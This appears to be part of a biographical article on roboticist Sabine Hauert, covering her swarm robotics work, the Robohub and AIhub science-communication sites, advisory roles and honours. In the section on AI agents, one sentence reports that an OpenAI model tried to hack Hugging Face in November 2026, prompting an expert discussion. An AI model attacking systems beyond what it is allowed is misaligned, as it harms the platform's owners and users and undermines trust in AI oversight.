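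A swarm is easier to check if people can read its programs. At EPFL, Hauert had to study flight paths to find out what an evolved neural network was doing. The DOTS robots use behaviour trees, which combine small named actions such as "explore" and "pick up" into sequences with fallbacks. In his doctoral research at Bristol, Jones had already used artificial evolution to produce behaviour trees on the robots themselves, and engineers can inspect these evolved trees directly.

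Hauert and Edmund Hunt, then a researcher in her laboratory, published *A checklist for safe robot swarms* in 2020. *Designing robot swarms* (2024), by Garzón Ramos and Hauert, cites it when discussing measures to protect a swarm and the people, animals and machines around it. The 2024 paper also cites *Trustworthy swarms* (2023), by James Wilson, Hauert and others, on the need for technology to monitor, explain and verify what robots do. Garzón Ramos and Hauert think this technology should cover rare situations as well as normal operation.

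The third, *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (2025), is by Alan Winfield, Swana, Jonathan Ives and Hauert. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz cite it in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (2026) on the conflict between autonomy and control. They expect this conflict to become harder to resolve when a robot's decisions come from an AI model with unpredictable outputs.

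Garzón Ramos was on the winning team in the DOTS competition before he joined the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. He and Hauert argue that engineers cannot settle these matters one at a time. They borrow three terms from the management theorist Russell Ackoff. In a *puzzle*, all the relevant factors are known, as when a researcher looks for rules that make robots gather in one place. A *problem* has several possible solutions and incomplete information. Their example is building a method, such as artificial evolution, that can design many behaviours automatically. A *mess* is a set of entangled problems that cannot be solved separately, and it has no agreed definition of success.

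Garzón Ramos and Hauert place real-world swarms in the last category, messes. Such a swarm has to learn from its surroundings, deal with strangers, satisfy regulators and make money. These demands can conflict. For example, a swarm that keeps learning after delivery may no longer behave as it did when engineers verified it. Garzón Ramos and Hauert call for new frameworks but do not offer a method for resolving the mess. Their argument explains why a robot swarm can work well in the laboratory for years without becoming a product. The DOTS retrieval test was close to what they call a puzzle, because it had one task and took place in a fixed room with no people in it.

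### Should swarm robots be simple?

In May 2026, Hauert gave a keynote in Paphos, Cyprus, at AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents. She argued that swarm robotics should move beyond large groups of simple, identical robots that rely only on local sensing and interaction. She wants specialised robots that use advances in AI, perceive their surroundings in more detail and share information through "global or quasi-global communication". Engineers would design them with the communities that use them.

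The DOTS paper had already rejected what it called the "mantra" of emergence from simple agents, mainly because good sensors and processors had become cheap. The call for near-global communication departs further from that idea. Each robot can still make its own decisions, so this is not central control, but robots that depend on a wide network may work poorly when it fails.

Experimental evidence supports researchers who favour local communication. Talamali, Saha and Marshall (2021), in *When less is more*, found that a swarm monitoring a changing environment adapted better when its robots had a shorter communication range. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* gives the example of drones over a forest fire that suddenly changes direction, which is close to Hauert's project. A plausible reason is that only a few robots notice a change at first, and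 with a long range they receive outdated opinions from all the others before they can persuade any of them. Hauert's flocking experiments had also led her to recommend short radio ranges, but her reason was to limit message traffic.

Changing the rules that simple robots follow can also improve their performance without better hardware. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, studied robots with noisy sensors and very little memory or communication that had to agree on the best of several options. When robots switched to a neighbour's opinion, influences from outside the group often left the swarm deadlocked. The swarm decided faster with cross-inhibition, a rule that biologists have observed in insect colonies and groups of neurons.

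There are also practical reasons to stay local. Legarda Herranz and colleagues argue that robots should rely on local perception so that the swarm can grow and work where there is no GPS. Strobel and colleagues point out that outside infrastructure may be impossible underwater, in mines or in space, and can become a bottleneck elsewhere. They agree with Hauert about AI but want the models to run on the robots themselves.

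How far the Talamali result counts against Hauert depends on what the robots share. In Jones and Hauert's logistics simulation, a newer sighting of a carrier always replaces an older one, so a majority with old information cannot override one robot with fresh information. Longer communication range should only help there, because a single sighting is reliable. If robots are making uncertain judgements, such as which part of a fire most needs help, they have to pool many opinions, and too much communication can then entrench the old answer. Shared coordinates also weaken the case for wide networks, because the robots using them obtained swarm-wide knowledge from local messages alone. Hauert's programme cannot apply equally to all her work, since a cancer nanoparticle has no room for a camera or a radio.

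*Facultative Swarming* (2026), by Zhou and Hunt, takes a position between the two. Hunt co-wrote the safety checklist and now has his own post at Bristol. The paper proposes robots that follow a central planner in good conditions and switch to swarming when the planner is overloaded, the network fails or radio signals would reveal the robots. Each part of the group compares the burden of the two modes. For central control, this is the resources it normally uses plus a penalty for current difficulties. For swarming, it is the efficiency lost by using local rules plus the later effort of recombining the robots' information. A safety margin stops the robots from switching repeatedly when the two are nearly equal. Zhou and Hunt agree with Hauert that robots should use a good network when they have one, which they think is most of the time in many settings. But they regard research on purely local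 swarms as essential, because the quality of the fallback depends on the local rules.

### Current grants

Hauert is principal investigator of "Trustworthy Robot Swarms to Power City-Scale Logistics", which runs from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2030. Moving from a 25 m² arena to a city will raise most of the issues that she and Garzón Ramos called a mess.

She is also part of Co-AIMS, a research hub on collaborative AI for sustainable manufacturing. Niels Lohse of the University of Birmingham leads the hub, which brings together six universities and has £13.7 million from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, according to that university's *New research hub could revolutionise AI-based manufacturing*. The University of Bristol's *Co-AIMS* page lists Hauert as principal investigator there from 31 October 2025 to 30 October 2032. She is also a co-investigator at the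 ESRC Centre for Sociodigital Futures, a social-science centre at Bristol, until April 2028. Hauert says the grants she has led or shared total more than £40 million.

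## Science communication, public advice and honours

Hauert began working on both swarms and science communication in 2006, in Dario Floreano's laboratory at EPFL. A podcast she helped make there led to two websites, Robohub and AIhub, and to the charity that now runs them.

### From a student podcast to Robohub

Floreano started the podcast under the name Talking Robots, with several of his doctoral students, including Hauert, Peter Dürr and Markus Waibel, as interviewers. It later became the Robots Podcast and then the Robohub Podcast. Robohub's *team* page lists Floreano as the only founder, but an older biography of Hauert in The Conversation calls her a co-founder. The podcast reached its 300th episode in 2020, and the notes for that episode, Robohub's *ep.300*, describe an all-volunteer team. By about 2022 Hauert had interviewed nearly 100 researchers for the podcast, according to her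 CV.

Hauert and Waibel co-founded Robohub in 2012, adding articles, videos and news to the podcast. Like the podcast, the site depended on volunteers. Its *join the team* page lists 15 in 8 countries, including researchers, journalists, web developers and a bus driver. Hauert was president of both Robohub and the ROBOTS Association, the non-profit that supported the site. From 2011 to 2014 she held an Agora grant, which the Swiss National Science Foundation gives for communication with the public.

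At Robohub, researchers write about their own work or give an interview, whereas many news sites send a journalist to cover research. Specialists select the incoming articles, editors help with the language, and the site promotes the result on social media. AIhub works in much the same way. Both sites are free to read and have guidelines for outlets that want to republish an article. The current version of Robohub's *about* page lists technology enthusiasts and the robotics community as the intended readers. The site hopes to reach everyone else when mainstream media pick up its stories.

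In December 2020 a notice on Robohub (2020) reported that the site had published more than 300 podcasts and 7,000 posts and videos since 2012, and had a million page views a year. Hauert's CV, last updated in about 2022, gives 1.5 million page views a year and states that Robohub and AIhub had helped over 1,000 robotics and AI practitioners communicate about their work. These are the organisers' own figures, and page views don't measure how much readers learned or how many were new to robotics. The 2020 notice also announced a "Champion Award" from Silicon Valley Robotics, an industry association. Its managing director, Andra Keay, was also on Robohub's core team, so the award was not entirely independent recognition.

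### AIhub and the charity

AIhub grew out of a conversation at a 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where Hauert met Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who was then leading AAAI. Hauert had just published an article on how researchers could take part in public discussion of AI. Hauert and Dietterich (2020) described the site in *Launching AIhub.org* as a way to reduce hype and let everyone have a meaningful discussion about how society uses AI.

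They spent much of the next four years gathering support from scientific organisations, and launched the site on 27 January 2020. A new non-profit, the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence, ran it. The association had ten trustees, with Hauert and Dietterich as executive trustees. Unlike Robohub, AIhub had a full-time managing editor from the start, Lucy Smith, who has a doctorate in physics and had been a scientific editor for a decade. In 2020 the site published over 230 posts by more than 100 contributors, as AIhub's *leading organisations form new charity* (2021) reports.

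The association became a registered UK charity on 17 March 2021. The Charity Commission's *Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* states that its legal purpose is to educate the public about AI, including its applications and ethics. By 2024 the association's name had replaced the ROBOTS Association's at the foot of Robohub's pages. It now publishes both sites with two staff, Smith and an assistant editor. Hauert remains an executive trustee, and the Charity Commission lists her as chair.

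The charity's supporters are mostly scientific societies and conferences, including AAAI, the machine-learning conference ICML, RoboCup and the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. According to the Charity Commission, the charity had an income of £64,840 in 2024 and spent £61,430. Its income in the three previous years ranged from £54,010 to £89,870, and the register shows no government grants or contracts.

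### The argument for joining the debate

Hauert set out the reasoning behind this work in "Shape the debate, don't shy from it", her contribution to *Robotics: Ethics of artificial intelligence*, which Nature published in May 2015. In the article, four researchers described their concerns about intelligent machines and proposed ways to reduce the risks to society. Stuart Russell asked AI researchers to take a position on autonomous weapons. Russ Altman wrote about sharing the benefits of AI fairly, and Manuela Veloso, who had supervised Hauert's robot-soccer project at Carnegie Mellon, wrote about robots and people working together.

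She had noticed that some researchers were so annoyed by exaggerated headlines that they had stopped speaking to the media, which she thought made the problem worse. Without researchers, the public, including taxpayers, investors and policymakers, would mostly hear that robots will take their jobs or that AI threatens human existence. She wanted experts to explain what the technology can do and where it fails. She recognised that few did so because many had no experience of it, it took time, an audience could take years to build, and universities rarely rewarded the effort.

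She asked funders and universities to change the incentives by considering shares, views and comments as well as citations when they award grants and promotions. She also suggested that AI and robotics organisations around the world pool a small part of their budgets, perhaps 0.1%, for joint communication.

The second proposal is modest. At that rate, the about £40 million in grants that Hauert has led or shared would provide £40,000, enough for about eight months of the charity's spending in 2024. The first proposal is riskier. Exaggerated stories also attract views and shares, so a university that promoted people for their audience could reward the hype that Hauert wanted to correct.

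She has given several talks against hype. Her CV lists "Dehyping Robotics" at a TEDx event in Berlin and as a keynote at a robotics conference in Genoa, and "Dehyping Robotics and AI" at an IBM conference in Las Vegas. She has also spoken at political party events. She gave a talk titled "Rise of the Machines: Mass Unemployment or Luxury for All" at a Conservative Party conference in Birmingham, and addressed a Green Party convention on whether robotics and AI threaten a green society. She helped to organise a science-communication workshop at a 2013 robotics conference, and has handled publicity or media for at least eight conferences since 2015.

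### Are researchers neutral guides?

Researchers who explain their field to the public also benefit when the public likes that field. Robohub acknowledged this in an earlier version of its *about* page, which said robotics experts have "a deep vested interest" in joining the discussion. AIhub advertised information from people in the field "without filter or intermediary". Publishing this way protects researchers from careless reporters, but it also leaves out good reporters, who would ask a critic for a second opinion.

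In 2021, Dietterich blamed sensational coverage of AI partly on science fiction and partly on research institutions and scientists who want attention. If he is right, removing journalists removes only some of the hype. He and Hauert set up the association as an independent body to keep its coverage impartial, and its support comes from many organisations, which makes it hard for any one of them to control the content. But nearly all of them represent AI or robotics researchers, so the association is less independent of the field as a whole.

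Robohub has published sharp criticism from within the field. In *Robotics needs to get political* (2015), published there four months before the Nature comment, Alan Winfield wrote that he had once believed brilliant inventions would improve society simply by being brilliant, but had come to think that "ethics need teeth", meaning that principles have to lead to standards and then to laws. He pointed to a draft British guide that set out 15 ethical hazards of robots and ways to reduce them, and he argued that robotics was too important to leave to the free market. Winfield was not replying to Hauert, and the two later wrote together about the governance of swarms. His point still shows a limit of her 2015 argument, because better information can help people see that a robot is unsafe or that its benefits go only to the rich, but someone must also have the power to act on it.

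### Her views on AI agents

Hauert chaired a discussion of agentic AI in August 2025, published as Robohub's *AIhub coffee corner* (2025). Agentic AI systems, usually built on large language models, take actions to complete a task. Hauert thought swarm researchers and the builders of these systems had complementary strengths. Over 20 years, her field had learned how groups of agents reach agreement and how to design their behaviour so that people can understand it. It had lacked individual robots that could make sense of their surroundings, and her group was trying language and vision models for that purpose.

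She also saw advantages in using many narrow agents. Each would have clearer goals, might use less energy and would be easier to verify than one system that does everything. She wondered whether this made the new wave "anti-AGI" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a single system with abilities as broad as a person's). She suggested that any general intelligence might belong to the group. Dietterich agreed that narrow components are almost the only hope of proving that a system works correctly.

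An example from Sanmay Das, another of the charity's trustees, shows why checking each component is not enough. Two online bookshops used programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price 10% above the other shop's, and the other set its price at 99% of the first shop's. Both rules are simple and look harmless, but together they multiplied the price by 1.1 × 0.99 = 1.089 in every round, and the book ended up at $17 million. A $50 book would reach that price in 150 rounds. Narrow agents are easier to verify individually, but engineers also have to test how they interact, as with the DOTS robots.

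Hauert was also worried about how people describe these systems. Once companies call several programs agents with jobs, articles start to appear about replacing whole teams of people. Dietterich went further, saying that virtually none of the "agentic systems" on offer were agents in his sense, because they had no more autonomy than an ordinary program.

The discussion is a fair basis for judging what AIhub can offer. The speakers knew the history well enough to recognise old ideas in new papers, and they were blunt about failures. They were also defending their own specialism against newcomers, and Michael Littman joked that the good news was that agents researchers still had jobs.

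The question of language came up again in November 2026, after an OpenAI model tried to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AIhub (2026) brought together Hauert and four other researchers to discuss how worrying such models are and whether "rogue" is a reasonable word for them.

Hauert's aim is swarms that "are, and should be, trusted", according to Complexity Digest's *Engineering a swarm*, the announcement of an April 2025 talk. This requires engineers to make swarms that deserve trust, not just ask the public to trust them.

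### Public advice and outside roles

Hauert served on the machine learning working group of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, from November 2015 to December 2017, according to the Royal Society's *Dr Sabine Hauert*. The mathematician Peter Donnelly chaired the group, whose report, *Machine learning: the power and promise of computers that learn by example*, came out in April 2017. A survey for the project had found that only 9% of people recognised the term "machine learning", although most knew of some of its uses, such as speech recognition.

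The report recommended that machine-learning researchers keep talking with the public and learn what people think of the technology, and that large research programmes include money for this. Hauert had asked funders for something similar in 2015, although the recommendation came from the whole group. She presented the findings on public attitudes at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and spoke at the report's launch in London.

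Hauert's main current role outside the university and the charity is on the board of directors of the Open Source Robotics Foundation. The foundation supports ROS, free software that laboratories and companies around the world use to build robots. Many of her own robots run on ROS, according to her biography at the Open Source Robotics Alliance.

Several other roles appear to have ended. In about 2022, Hauert Lab listed her as a member of the leadership group of the UK Robotics Growth Partnership, which advised government and industry. It also listed her on two IEEE Robotics and Automation Society boards, one for industry and one for electronic products and services. In 2026 the University of Bristol said only that she "has contributed her expertise" to the partnership and the IEEE boards. The CV also listed the Royal Society's data policy committee, from 2017, and two boards of the European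 robotics association euRobotics, from 2016.

### Honours

Apart from the RoboCup win in 2005, Hauert's early prizes were mostly for communication. She won a best-video award in artificial intelligence in 2008, another video prize in 2011 for a film about flying robots inspired by biology, and a European Podcast Award in the Swiss non-profit category in 2012. In 2013 she was selected as a young scientist to attend the Lindau meeting with Nobel laureates. In 2016 her research made her runner-up for the Society for Experimental Biology's President's Medal in cell biology.

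Hauert's highest honour is an honorary OBE (Officer of the Order of the British Empire) for services to robotics. The University of Bristol announced the award in 2026. She called it "a wonderful surprise" and said she would keep supporting science communication alongside her research.

"Honorary" refers to the recipient's nationality, not to a lower grade of award. The UK gives honorary awards, with the King's approval, to foreign nationals who have made an outstanding contribution to the country, as *Honorary British awards to foreign nationals 2026* (2026) explains. They do not appear in the New Year or Birthday honours lists. The government announces them separately once it has formal approval, according to *Outstanding contributions to the UK recognised*.
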